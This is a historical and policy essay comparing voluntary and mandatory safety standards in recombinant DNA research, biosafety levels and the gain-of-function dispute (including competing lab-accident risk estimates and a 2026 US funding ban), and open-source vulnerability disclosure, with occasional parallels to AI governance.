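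Two years later John Morrow, another of Berg's students, worked with Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer to put frog DNA into *E. coli*, and the bacteria copied it. This suggested that bacteria could carry genes from almost any animal. In July 1974 a National Academy of Sciences committee led by Berg published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter asking scientists to postpone two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria types of drug resistance that they didn't already have, and the other joined genes from animal viruses to plasmids. James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, signed the letter, as did Boyer and Cohen, whose technique was at issue. Stanford applied for a patent on that technique four months later.

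The letter carried no penalties, but *Standards in biosafety & biosecurity* (Hadshar, 2023) reports that scientists observed the moratorium internationally. It bases this on a published history and an account by an organizer of the conference that followed.

### The range of opinion

People who wanted strict limits had different reasons. Pollack worried about infection. The biologist Ethan Signer belonged to a branch of Science for the People, a group of politically radical scientists, and worried more about eugenics and who would control the research. The group held that scientists alone should not decide who benefited from genetic engineering and who bore its risks. By 1977 the Nobel laureates George Wald and Macfarlane Burnet were backing a coalition that feared biological accidents and expected commercial interests to weaken the rules. The environmental organization Friends of the Earth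 sued that year to stop all recombinant DNA research.

Others emphasized the benefits. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg said in 1974 that the technique might completely change how the drug industry made insulin and antibiotics. Cohen campaigned against legislation.

Risk estimates also depended on whose experiment was being judged. According to Quartz's *What AI mavens can learn from a 1975 genetics conference*, Berg noticed that scientists acknowledged the risks of other people's work but not of their own. This resembles the self-trust in Tan's model of an AI race. Stanley Falkow, who worked on plasmids, complained that the strictest prohibitions fell on people who studied microorganisms. He recalled that virologists' interests had heavily influenced the discussions.

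Nobody could settle these arguments by measuring the hazard, because that meant doing the experiments. *Trust in Science* quotes Philippe Kourilsky, who attended the 1975 conference, describing the analysis as "locked up in concentric circles of ignorance".

### What Asilomar agreed on

The conference met at Asilomar, on the California coast, from February 24 to 27, 1975. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, counted 155 participants, 21 of them from the news media. The organizers had mainly invited people who were doing such research, planned to do it or could advise on its hazards. According to Yi, they considered inviting Signer but decided against it. Baltimore, one of the organizers, opened the meeting by excluding discussion of military uses and the genetic engineering of humans. Agreement was easier because the meeting mostly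 left out people whose objections containment could not meet and questions it could not answer.

On the last day the participants debated a draft section by section and voted by show of hands. They disagreed about the size of the risks, but almost all accepted that every experiment should include containment. The published statement, *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), acknowledges that assessments of the risks may differ. It recommends matching the containment to whatever risk people agree to assign to an experiment, a rule that those with different assessments could accept. It also recommends that standards be stricter at the beginning and change as knowledge improves.

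This order gave worried scientists strict rules immediately and gave skeptics a promise that evidence could loosen them. Voting also kept any one laboratory from deciding for everyone by going ahead alone, which is roughly what Bostrom and colleagues recommend to counter the unilateralist's curse.

### How the 1976 rules sorted experiments

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US government funder of biomedical research, turned these principles into detailed rules. Its advisory committee agreed on a draft in December 1975. Fredrickson, the NIH's director, said in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that the committee had succeeded in "scaling conjectural hazards by parliamentary procedure". The NIH issued the guidelines in June 1976.

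*A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) describes the scheme's two kinds of containment. One of these, physical containment, had four levels. P1 meant standard microbiological practice. Between them, P2 and P3 added equipment such as safety cabinets, and air pressure lower than in the rest of the building so that air would flow in and not out. P4 required an isolated facility built for maximum containment. The later BSL-1 to BSL-4 levels grade laboratories in a similar way.

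Biological containment meant using a host that would survive poorly if it escaped. Most experiments used *E. coli* K12, a laboratory strain that doesn't usually settle in the human gut.

- EK1 was K12 with existing plasmids or bacterial viruses that rarely spread to other bacteria.
- EK2 was a version that scientists had weakened further, for example by making it need special nutrients or die in contact with bile salts. Laboratory tests had to show that the inserted DNA would survive outside special conditions no more than once in 100 million cases.
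- EK3 was an EK2 system that had also passed tests in animals, including humans or other primates. By January 1977 nobody had submitted one for certification.

Suppose a biologist in 1976 wants to put chicken genes into *E. coli*. The biologist first checks the list of experiments that the NIH had deferred, such as those using genes for botulinum toxin or DNA from the most dangerous pathogens. Chicken genes are not on it, so the biologist next looks up the source of the DNA. Inserting a mixture of fragments from all of a chicken's DNA requires P3 and EK2, because the mixture could include unknown and possibly harmful genes. If the biologist uses a fragment that is 99 percent pure and has evidence that it contains no harmful genes, containment can drop one step on either scale. Once a bacterial colony carries a single, thoroughly studied and harmless piece, work can continue at P2 and EK1.

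| DNA inserted into *E. coli* K12 | Containment required |
|---|---|
| Mixed fragments from a bird | P3 and EK2 |
| Purified, harmless fragment from a bird | P2 and EK2, or P3 and EK1 |
| Fully studied, harmless clone from a bird | P2 and EK1 |
| Mixed fragments from an adult primate | P4 and EK2, or P3 and EK3 |
| Mixed fragments from a primate embryo | P3 and EK2 |
| Gene for botulinum toxin | Not permitted |

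Primate DNA needed the most containment because it might carry hidden viruses that infect humans, though DNA from embryos was less likely to. Since no EK3 host existed, work with adult primate DNA in practice required one of the few P4 laboratories.

With a table like this, a biologist who thought bird DNA harmless could argue for moving it down a level without arguing against having rules. The lowest levels required little more than good laboratory habits, so even someone who thought the risk was very low had little reason to refuse them. Having two scales also let laboratories use a weaker host instead of a more expensive building.

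The containment levels were still guesses, and other experts could guess differently. Singer told California legislators in January 1977 that countries were taking precautions without any demonstration that the experiments could produce hazardous organisms (*Testimony/California State Legislature*). Britain's rules, also from 1976, defined the lower physical levels somewhat more strictly and the highest more loosely, and prohibited no experiments outright. The rules differed even though *E. coli* was equally dangerous on both sides of the Atlantic. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes how European molecular biologists compared the two systems and left each country to choose.

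### Who had to comply

The NIH made its rules a condition of funding. Grant applicants had to estimate the hazard and describe their containment, a committee at their institution certified the facilities, and NIH reviewers checked the result. Other federal agencies adopted the same rules for research they funded. Companies that took no federal money could comply voluntarily.

The funding condition filled a gap, because by the spring of 1976 the voluntary agreements made at Asilomar about a year earlier were, in Fredrickson's words, "losing their hold on the scientists".

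Even funded scientists didn't always follow the new rules. In early 1977 a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned rat insulin genes with a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified, apparently by mistake. According to Yi, the laboratory discovered the breach on February 4 but kept working with the clones before eventually destroying them. Several groups were racing to clone insulin at the time. An observer in Boyer's laboratory at the same university wrote that among its young scientists "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules". In terms of the inequality in the first section, the expected loss to rivals was high and the danger seemed remote.

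Genentech, the company that Boyer co-founded in 1976, legally avoided the most expensive requirement, a P4 laboratory. Cloning the natural human insulin gene required one, so the company contracted with chemists who could build the gene artificially, which the guidelines did not cover. This did not obviously increase the risk, because an artificial gene could not bring along the unknown viruses that made primate DNA worrying.

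### Did companies comply better than universities?

Hadshar suggests, with 60 percent confidence, that voluntary compliance may sometimes be higher than mandated compliance, and gives the NIH guidelines as an example. The main support is Berg's belief that industry followed the rules more closely than almost any academic center did. Hadshar also cites Katja Grace's 2015 history of Asilomar, but the two sources are not independent. Grace interviewed Berg for the history, as MIRI's *New report* (2015) notes, and the passage Hadshar quotes draws on that interview.

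Better evidence comes from the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programs for Congress. Its *Role of Institutional Biosafety Committees* (1987) surveyed the chairs of all 312 biosafety committees registered with the NIH and received 261 replies, 205 from public institutions and 56 from companies. The registered companies did more than public institutions on most of the discretionary measures. Their committees also seemed slightly better informed. Among company chairs, 26 percent thought it at least somewhat likely that research needing review was going on without the committee's knowledge, compared with 35 percent at public institutions.

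However, GAO estimated that only about half of the companies doing recombinant DNA research had registered a committee. Companies that volunteer for oversight are probably more careful than those that don't. The last column of the table halves the registered companies' figures to give the rate for all companies if the unregistered half did none of these things.

| Practice | Public institutions | Registered companies | All companies, worst case |
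|---|---|---|---|
| Provides biosafety training | 92% | 98% | 49% |
| Monitors workers' health | 30% | 66% | 33% |
| Adopted stricter guidelines than the NIH's | 20% | 50% | 25% |
| Raised containment above the requirement | 19% | 36% | 18% |

On this assumption, most of the companies' advantage disappears and they fall far behind on training. This is surely too harsh, since some unregistered companies must have trained their staff and others may have done only work that the NIH had exempted by then. The survey also came 11 years after the guidelines and relied on committee chairs' reports about their own organizations. It supports Hadshar's claim for companies that chose to register, but the claim remains unproven for industry as a whole, where the floor depends on companies about which GAO had no answers.

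Oversight was also weak where it was mandatory. Montana State University received federal money and had done recombinant DNA research for several years, but did not officially set up a biosafety committee until December 1986. The following June, one of its professors injected altered bacteria into elm trees without the required approval. The university's president reprimanded him, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told him to get prior review in future. The university's committee later concluded that the NIH rules probably didn't apply to that strain, though the EPA's rules did. If enforcement was generally this weak, a company could easily do better than a university by taking ordinary care.

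### Legislation, liability or shared norms

Fear of legislation influenced the scientists early on. One speaker at Asilomar warned that doing nothing would lead to a public backlash and new laws, and an organizer told Hadshar that the recommendations were partly a defensive move to keep the issue away from Congress. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* (2021) lists the prospect of government intervention among the conditions that make self-governance more likely, though based on only six cases.

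Local governments and Congress both considered regulating the research themselves. In 1976 Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard and MIT, held hearings on it, as did Ann Arbor, San Diego and New York. Cambridge later passed its own ordinance. Harvard's Walter Gilbert, whose group became caught up in the Cambridge controversy, ended up doing insulin work in a P4 laboratory in Britain. Members of Congress introduced 12 bills in 1977 and 1978. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) describes proposals ranging from laboratory licenses to a complete moratorium pending a risk assessment. One Senate bill and one House bill got through committee, but neither reached the floor. A milder bill in 1980, which would have required companies and others outside the NIH rules to notify the government of their work, also failed.

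*An International Approach to Biotechnology Safety*, a study for the United Nations Industrial Development Organization, credits the guidelines with preventing these laws. Fredrickson gives more weight to lobbying by scientists, after which legislators gradually lost interest. The explanations are compatible, since lobbyists could argue that working rules already existed.

Companies were still doing more than the rules required in 1987, long after the bills had failed, so the threat of a new law can't fully explain their caution. Berg thought it was because their plants stood among houses. If neighbors had learned that a company was ignoring the guidelines, he believed, they would have picketed it and closed it down, so building a very secure facility was cheaper. Companies also had more money for safety than universities did. A local government or a federal agency required some companies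 to follow the guidelines. Stanford said it would add the same requirement to licenses for its patent, though Yi finds little evidence that patents controlled how people used the technology.

Fredrickson admitted that the NIH had limited power to protect trade secrets in the documents companies submitted. This may be one reason so many companies never registered, and not registering for that reason doesn't imply that they thought the research was safe.

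Shared norms best explain why scientists obeyed the moratorium, since there was no penalty for breaking it. It covered only certain experiments, lasted less than a year, and applied to a small field whose leaders had signed the letter calling for it. Once there was money to be made from insulin, norms alone were not enough to ensure compliance with safety rules, even in one signatory's laboratory.

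### Relaxing the rules

Fredrickson thought the guidelines clearly needed revision within six months. The molecular biologists who wrote them had consulted too few experts on infectious disease, who knew how unlikely *E. coli* K12 was to become an epidemic pathogen. Changing one or two genes generally does not make a harmless bacterium dangerous, and usually makes it less able to survive. But the NIH had not included a procedure for revising the rules, and lawsuits, hearings and environmental reviews delayed the new version until January 1979.

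The revised guidelines exempted many experiments and were easier to change. In January 1980 the NIH lowered the requirements for work with K12, which about 80 percent of studies used, and in July 1981 it exempted that work. Baltimore, who had helped organize Asilomar, and Allan Campbell proposed in 1981 to make the rules a voluntary code without penalties. The advisory committee instead voted 17 to 3 in February 1982 for a version that remained mandatory for institutions with NIH funding. By 1987 only about 16 percent of the research covered by the original guidelines still needed a committee's prior approval.

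Supporters of Asilomar can say that the later loosening of the rules was always the plan. The 1975 statement called for strict standards that would change with the evidence, and they did, though more slowly than the scientists wanted. Skeptics can answer that the evidence showed the fears had been exaggerated from the start. UNIDO found no sign that the research had harmed people, animals or the environment. While most work was under containment, the lack of harm could have meant either that the precautions worked or that they were unnecessary. It became stronger evidence when no harm appeared after the NIH relaxed the rules. Together with the risk studies, it suggests that the skeptics were closer to the truth about the hazard.

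They were not necessarily right about what to do in 1975, when nobody had the evidence. Waiting delayed research, but scientists could make up for lost time more easily than they could recall an escaped organism. Yi gives a less flattering reason for the relaxation, arguing that the push to commercialize genetic engineering contributed to it. The prospect of profit certainly gave scientists and companies a motive for seeking looser rules, though the findings about K12 would have justified loosening them anyway.

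The hazard turned out to be small, so the rules were never tested against a serious one. The uncertified plasmid in San Francisco did no known harm, and neither did the companies that stayed off the NIH's register. If the organisms had been as dangerous as Pollack feared, an accident at any one of those laboratories could have caused serious harm, however careful the others had been.

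## Biosafety levels and the dispute over making viruses more dangerous

The 1976 guidelines covered only recombinant DNA. For work with microbes in general, American laboratories rely on *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (BMBL), a manual that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the NIH first published in 1984. It describes four biosafety levels, BSL-1 to BSL-4, and Anthropic later modeled its AI Safety Levels on them. Laboratories around the world use these levels or similar ones. Scientists who use the same levels still disagree about the danger of experiments that make viruses spread more easily, and their risk estimates differ by a factor of many millions.

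### What each level adds

Each level includes the precautions of the lower levels. The table follows the summary in the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025).

| Level | Organisms | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | Well-studied organisms that don't consistently make healthy adults ill | Standard practices on an open bench, with trained and supervised staff |
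| BSL-2 | Organisms that cause human disease and pose a moderate hazard | Training with pathogens, restricted access during work, and safety cabinets for anything that may splash or create airborne droplets |
| BSL-3 | Organisms that may cause serious or fatal disease when inhaled | Training with potentially lethal pathogens, decontamination of all waste, and special engineering of the building |
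| BSL-4 | Dangerous, exotic organisms that spread through the air, are often fatal and have no vaccine or treatment | The most thorough training, access controlled by the laboratory supervisor, and maximum containment |

The institution that hosts a project chooses its biosafety level in consultation with the scientist in charge. They have to consider the procedure as well as the organism. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, health workers ran rapid tests outside laboratories, while scientists who grew the same virus needed much stricter containment. This flexibility is sensible, but it means people who want an experiment to go ahead also help judge how dangerous it is.

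### Why the manual is not law

CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition* describes itself as advisory in its foreword, which explains that no single document could cover every combination of risks and precautions. Deborah Wilson, an NIH editor of the manual, told a 2016 National Academies workshop that it is advisory because the CDC and the NIH have no regulatory authority in this area. She asked the participants whether the manual should become more prescriptive. Tom Ksiazek of the University of Texas Medical Branch preferred to keep it performance-based, meaning that it describes the result a laboratory should achieve and leaves the method open.

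The manual can still become binding indirectly. Some federal agencies require grant recipients to follow it. A separate law covers select agents, a list of especially dangerous organisms and toxins. Anyone who holds one, including a private company, must register with the government and have an approved safety plan. The regulations recommend the manual as a guide for that plan. The select agent program had 226 registered organizations in 2023. But the Congressional Research Service notes that the United States has no national standards for designing, building or running a high-containment laboratory.

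### How the levels spread abroad

The World Health Organization (WHO) published its own *Laboratory Biosafety Manual* in 1983. WHO (2021) describes it as a de facto global standard on which countries base their national rules. Some countries have also based regulations on the American manual, so advice that is optional in the United States may be compulsory elsewhere. Canada put its biosafety standard under a 2009 law. Russia issued its first biosafety regulations in 1993. China issued its first in the early 2000s, partly in response to the SARS outbreak.

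Hadshar is 90 percent confident that people deliberately promoted compliance with the standards abroad, for example by funding biosafety associations and offering training. Scientists who trained in another country brought its habits home, and some laboratories followed the standards to gain access to markets. Hadshar also thinks voluntary standards may spread across borders more easily than regulation. In each of these cases, a laboratory could adopt the standards without agreeing with others about how dangerous the work was.

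In the fourth edition of its biosafety manual, WHO moved away from matching each class of pathogen to a numbered level. It now asks each laboratory to assess its own risks and choose the most effective precautions it can afford. According to ABSA's *Summary of Changes to the World Health Organization Laboratory Biosafety Manual*, the new edition covers BSL-2 and BSL-3 topics together as "heightened control measures". The new approach lets poorer laboratories save their money for the work that needs it. It also makes it harder to check whether laboratories' practices are converging, because two laboratories can follow the manual and still take different precautions with the same virus.

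Nobody knows how well laboratories comply, and anyone calculating the risk of an accident has little data to use. Wilson told the workshop that several task forces had recommended a central record of laboratory infections, but that none existed. Ksiazek said safety officers relied on anecdotes because so few people did research on biosafety. Even the number of BSL-3 laboratories worldwide is unknown, according to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*, which counts 1,362 in the United States in 2008.

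### A pandemic every thousand years, or every 33 billion

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties. Most of it is uncontroversial, and the dispute is about experiments that could make a pathogen more dangerous to people. The dispute became public in 2011, after two laboratories had made versions of H5N1 bird flu that spread more easily between mammals. H5N1 had killed about 60 percent of the people with confirmed infections but rarely spread between people. The scientists hoped to learn which genetic changes health agencies should watch for. *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates* recounts how a US advisory board asked them to delay publication because it feared the results could help someone build a weapon. In early 2012 flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause in such experiments, which lasted more than eight months.

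The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity expert Thomas Inglesby then tried to put a number on the risk of an accident. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, started with reports from US laboratories that handled select agents. Workers in BSL-3 laboratories had caught four infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2 percent per laboratory per year. Published models put the chance that an infection with a transmissible flu virus would spread out of control at between 5 and 60 percent. Multiplying the two gives

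0.2% × (5% to 60%) = 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory-year

One estimate is that a single laboratory would cause one pandemic in every 1,000 to 10,000 years of work. An estimate based on records from the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, which count hours worked, was higher, with a 0.05 to 0.6 percent chance of a pandemic per full-time worker per year.

Past flu pandemics infected 24 to 38 percent of the world's population. With a fatality rate between 1 and 60 percent, this implies roughly 17 million to 1.6 billion deaths. (The paper prints a lower bound of 2 million, apparently a slip, since its expected toll of at least 2,000 deaths per laboratory-year requires about 20 million.)

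Ron Fouchier, whose group at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam had done one of the H5N1 studies, replied in January 2015. Fouchier, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, used the same accident reports but adjusted them for his own laboratory. None of the reported infections involved a virus, so he took the rate to be below one in 70,000 per worker per year. He then reduced it in steps:

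- Airtight cabinets, training and working in pairs cut it tenfold, to 1.4 in a million.
- Vaccination, which he took to be 65 percent effective, lowered it to 5 in 10 million.
- Antiviral drugs after any exposure, 80 percent effective, lowered it to 1 in 10 million.

With ten people in the laboratory, that means less than one infection in a million years. Fouchier also divided the 5 to 60 percent chance of spread by 100 because a vaccinated and treated worker would shed less virus, by another 100 because the worker would go into quarantine, and by 2 because the virus was adapted to ferrets. The result was at most 3 in 100,000, so an accident leading to further infection would occur less than once in 33 billion years, more than twice the age of the universe.

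### Where the gap comes from

The two estimates for one laboratory differ by a factor of about 39 million. The table splits this gap into factors for Fouchier's changes and includes the objections from Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*. The factors are calculated from the papers' figures and multiply to the full gap.

| Fouchier's change | Lowers the risk by a factor of | Objection from Lipsitch and Inglesby |
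|---|---|---|
| Counts only infections with viruses | 4 | Finding none in so few years doesn't show that the rate is low |
| Counts per worker, with 10 workers instead of an average of 34 | 3.4 | People with access differ greatly in how much time they spend in the laboratory |
| Better cabinets, training and pairs | 10 | The number is arbitrary |
| Vaccination | 2.9 | Many workers in the accident data already had vaccines |
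| Antiviral drugs | 5 | They help only if someone notices the exposure |
| Less virus shed | 100 | The reduction is probably 5 to 8 at best |
| Quarantine | 100 | It also depends on noticing the exposure in time |
| Virus adapted to ferrets | 2 | Nobody can know this before the experiment |

Accident records and drug trials support only a small part of the gap. The tenfold, hundredfold and twofold reductions are largely Fouchier's assumptions, and together they account for a factor of 200,000. He acknowledges that nobody has exact figures for how well each safety measure works, but calls his assumptions conservative.

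The first objection in the table is statistical. If no infection occurs in 2,044 laboratory-years, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 divided by 2,044, or 0.15 percent. That is close to the 0.2 percent Fouchier wanted to replace.

A more serious weakness is that several of Fouchier's safeguards fail together when a worker doesn't notice an infection. That worker gets no antiviral drugs, isn't quarantined and may infect others as easily as anyone else. Suppose this happens with one infection in ten and all of Fouchier's other numbers are right. The highest risk in his range would still be very low, at one accident in roughly 7 million years, but this modest change to one assumption would have made it about 5,000 times greater.

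It also leaves out accidents that start elsewhere. In three incidents that the CDC had recently made public, staff sent dangerous material out of a high-containment laboratory because they wrongly believed it was harmless. One shipment contained an undetected, highly pathogenic bird flu virus. A sealed cabinet and a vaccinated team don't protect people in the laboratory that receives such a package.

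Fouchier pointed out that a decade of flu transmission studies had produced no recorded infections, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* reports that 14 laboratories were modifying bird flu to spread through the air between mammals as of 2017. Even if each had a 0.2 percent chance of an infection every year, the expected number across all 14 over ten years would be only 0.28, so the lack of recorded infections is consistent with both estimates.

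Lipsitch and Inglesby's figure has problems too. They listed reasons it might be too high. For example, laboratories that do this work take extra precautions, and a virus that spreads among ferrets may not spread among people. It might also be too low, since their data came from the United States and other countries may have weaker standards.

*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* summarizes a later assessment by the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific, which put the chance that US research of this kind would accidentally cause a pandemic at 0.002 to 0.1 percent per year. Even the low end, equivalent to one pandemic in 50,000 years, is far closer to Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate than to Fouchier's.

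The two sides were also estimating different things. Lipsitch and Inglesby calculated the risk for an ordinary BSL-3 laboratory, while Fouchier calculated it for his own in Rotterdam, which had precautions well beyond BSL-3. He wanted the research to resume only in laboratories with comparable conditions. Even if he was right about the risk in Rotterdam, the danger to the public would depend mostly on the least careful laboratory doing similar work.

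Supporters and critics of the experiments also disagreed about the benefits. Supporters say that knowing the danger signs helps health agencies decide which animal viruses to watch and which vaccines to prepare. Lipsitch and Inglesby answered that the same money could pay for safer flu research, and that no one had ever identified a pandemic strain in advance. They also saw a tension in Fouchier's argument that viruses adapted to ferrets often turn out to be harmless to people. If that is true, the experiments are less dangerous, but their results are also a poor guide to which natural viruses threaten people.

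### Coronavirus research at BSL-2 and BSL-3

Laboratories that use the same biosafety scale can also assign similar work to different levels. In July 2020 Shi Zhengli, who led research on bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, told the journal *Science* that her laboratory did its coronavirus research at BSL-2 or BSL-3. Ralph Baric's group at the University of North Carolina worked with closely related viruses at BSL-3.

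BSL-2 is for organisms that pose a moderate hazard, and BSL-3 is for those that may cause serious disease when inhaled. A bat virus related to SARS but not known to have infected a person could fall under either. A cautious laboratory would handle it at BSL-3, as it would SARS, while a less cautious one would use BSL-2 until there was evidence that the virus harms people.

The NIH paid for some of the Wuhan research through the nonprofit EcoHealth Alliance. The Congressional Research Service describes one study in which scientists combined parts of different bat coronaviruses and found that the resulting viruses could infect human cells. Critics say the funding pause that the US government announced in 2014 should have covered this work. Others disagree because the original virus could already infect human cells, and the NIH reportedly concluded that the pause did not apply. People also disputed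 how much containment the research needed.

None of this shows where COVID-19 came from. A laboratory's choice of BSL-2 is evidence about its precautions, not about whether the pandemic virus was ever there. In December 2024, the majority on a House subcommittee concluded that the virus probably emerged from a laboratory or research accident. The minority considered both a natural origin and an accident plausible.

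### US rules from 2014 to 2025

In October 2014, after the H5N1 controversy and several accidents in government laboratories, the White House paused new federal funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. It asked researchers with other funding to stop voluntarily. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases sent 18 letters to 14 institutions about projects it thought the pause covered.

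In 2017, a review system usually called P3CO replaced the pause. It covered research expected to create, transfer or use enhanced potential pandemic pathogens. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) could fund such projects after a special review. No other agency set up its own process. HHS kept its assessments confidential, so outsiders cannot easily judge how strict they were.

In May 2024 the White House issued a broader policy to take effect a year later. It would have combined P3CO with the rules for "dual-use" research, meaning work that someone could misuse to cause harm. In May 2025, before that policy could replace the older system, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research and called for a new policy.

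### The 2026 ban

The government released that policy in July 2026. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". Research falls under the ban if it could have significant negative consequences for society and if it aims at, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving at least one of these outcomes:

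- making a biological agent more harmful
- weakening immunity or the effect of a vaccine against it
- making it resist treatment or evade detection
- making it more stable or easier to spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- creating an eradicated or extinct agent again

Scientists must state in writing whether their proposal meets the definition. If the research only might produce one of these outcomes, their institution and a new federal review board must examine it before an agency can fund it. A scientist whose federally funded project unexpectedly appears to meet the definition must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. An institution can lose its current federal funding for violations and become ineligible for life sciences grants for up to five years.

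The policy also bans federal funding for any life sciences research in "countries of concern", or with listed institutions or individuals abroad. Agencies can fund potentially dangerous research in other countries with inadequate oversight only after assessing the risk and the institution's ability to supervise the work properly.

The ban does not cover privately funded research. Institutions without federal money are "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar oversight, and refusing may count against them if they apply for funding later. The ban also exempts purely computational work, such as designing a new organism on a computer, unless it involves one of the listed foreign entities.

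The administration argues that some experiments are too dangerous to justify whatever scientists might learn from them. ASPR, the preparedness office at HHS, adds in *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* that one clear standard will replace several complex and subjective policies, and that scientists can still do basic research and develop vaccines and treatments.

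Many scientists are unconvinced. According to Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), the American Society for Microbiology warned that the broad categories could hamper responses to future outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, would rather spend money on safer facilities and training. Brenna Doran, an infection-prevention consultant, asked what gap another oversight committee would fill.

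The concern about the ban's breadth is reasonable. Fouchier noted in 2015 that scientists had made the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine by adapting viruses to grow in laboratory cells, and such adaptation can change which hosts a virus infects. This work would fall outside the ban only because it is unlikely to have serious consequences for society. The ban's scope depends heavily on how people judge those consequences, so the standard may be less clear than the government suggests.

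The scientist proposing the research makes that judgment first. Two people who disagree about risk as much as Fouchier and Lipsitch do could honestly describe the same experiment differently on the form. Funding agencies check the statements, and the review board may audit up to a quarter of those that report no dangerous research, which gives the government some protection against this. The government gave agencies 120 days to issue detailed guidance. In July, NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) continued the hold on projects the agency had already flagged until its own requirements were ready.

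### Does a funding ban raise the floor?

Institutions that depend on federal grants must now check all their life sciences research against the definition of dangerous research and report any project that meets it but is funded by someone else. They will probably comply whatever their virologists think of the danger, because a university is unlikely to risk five years of grants for one experiment.

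The effect is weaker elsewhere. Gryphon Scientific estimated in 2023 that about a quarter of US research on human pathogens takes place in the private sector. The Congressional Research Service warns that restrictions could push gain-of-function research into private laboratories or into countries with fewer rules, but it gives no count of projects that have moved. A scientist who moved would also need a new funder and a suitable laboratory, so some would choose a safer experiment instead.

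But even a little relocation could matter. Suppose a ban closes ten laboratories that each have a 0.01 percent chance per year of starting a pandemic. If one reopens somewhere where that chance is 0.1 percent, the total risk is the same as before. Both figures are within Lipsitch and Inglesby's range.

If the United States stops funding this research, its inspectors may have less access to the laboratories that continue it. The European Union and the NIH both funded Fouchier's transmission research, so it would not necessarily have ended without American money. The CDC inspected his laboratory every three years under the US rules for overseas laboratories handling select agents.

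When *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen* (Klotz and Sylvester, 2014) reviewed the danger, no international rules determined whether such projects could go ahead. The 2026 policy encourages other countries to stop the research but cannot compel them to. The administration acknowledges that it would need new legislation to stop all of the research domestically.

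## Open-source software: when to publish a security flaw

A security flaw, or vulnerability, is a programming mistake that lets someone do something on a computer that its owner has not allowed. A person who finds one in an open-source project can keep it secret, tell the project's maintainers privately, or publish it at once. Keeping it secret leaves the flaw in place for the next person to find. A private report gives the maintainers time to write a patch, though they may not write one. Publication tells users and attackers about the flaw at the same time. It can't be undone, and any finder can publish without anyone else's agreement, so the unilateralist's curse applies.

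Most researchers now practice coordinated disclosure, which means they tell the software maker privately and publish after a fix or an agreed date. This practice developed partly because some researchers had refused to wait before publishing.

### Does publication arm attackers?

In *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (2001), Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response center, argued against publishing the details of security flaws. Five worms (programs that spread between computers by themselves) had done billions of dollars of damage in the previous year. All five used flaws for which someone had published step-by-step instructions, and some copied the published code and file names. Publication had not made users protect themselves either, since some patches had been available for a year before the worms struck. Culp wanted researchers to report a flaw privately, wait for the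 patch, and then describe the danger and the remedy without explaining how to exploit the flaw.

The security expert Bruce Schneier replied the following month in *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure* (2001), which describes the danger from a flaw as a curve over time. The danger rises when someone finds the flaw, rises again as the news spreads, and jumps when someone writes a tool that lets unskilled people exploit it. A patch lowers the danger, though never to zero because many people don't install patches. Schneier calls the area under this curve the window of exposure. Secrecy keeps the danger low, while publication can shorten the time it lasts. For example, one unit of danger a day for 200 days of secrecy adds up to the same area as ten units a day for 20 days after publication.

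The better policy depends mostly on whether attackers would find the flaw anyway. Culp's argument works if attackers usually learn of it from the researcher. Schneier thought attackers had sometimes known about a flaw for months or years, in which case secrecy mainly protects the maker's reputation. He also thought secrecy had failed before. CERT, a coordination center founded in 1988, used to withhold details until there was a fix, so makers had no reason to hurry and left many flaws unfixed for years.

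Both men had commercial interests in the question, since Microsoft's products had many flaws and Schneier's company sold security services. They also agreed on more than their language suggests. Schneier favored giving the maker a few weeks' notice. He opposed distributing easy-to-use attack tools and publishing flaws in systems that nobody could fix quickly, such as air traffic control. They disagreed mainly about how much detail to publish and whether the finder or the maker should choose the date.

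### From mailing lists to deadlines

The main place to publish was Bugtraq, a mailing list that Scott Chasin started in November 1993 out of frustration with CERT and similar bodies. Its policy was full disclosure, meaning members published flaws whether or not the software's maker had responded. By February 2000 it had more than 40,000 subscribers.

Makers complained that researchers gave them no chance to respond, or cited an "unwritten" standard of advance notice. In June 2000 a researcher known only by a pseudonym, rain forest puppy (2000), in *RFPolicy for vulnerability disclosure*, answered by writing a standard down. Nobody had to adopt it, but anyone could copy it. The second version, *Full Disclosure Policy (RFPolicy) v2.0* (2000), drew on more than 400 suggestions and works as follows:

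- The finder emails the maintainer, who has five working days to reply.
- If there is no reply, the finder should publish.
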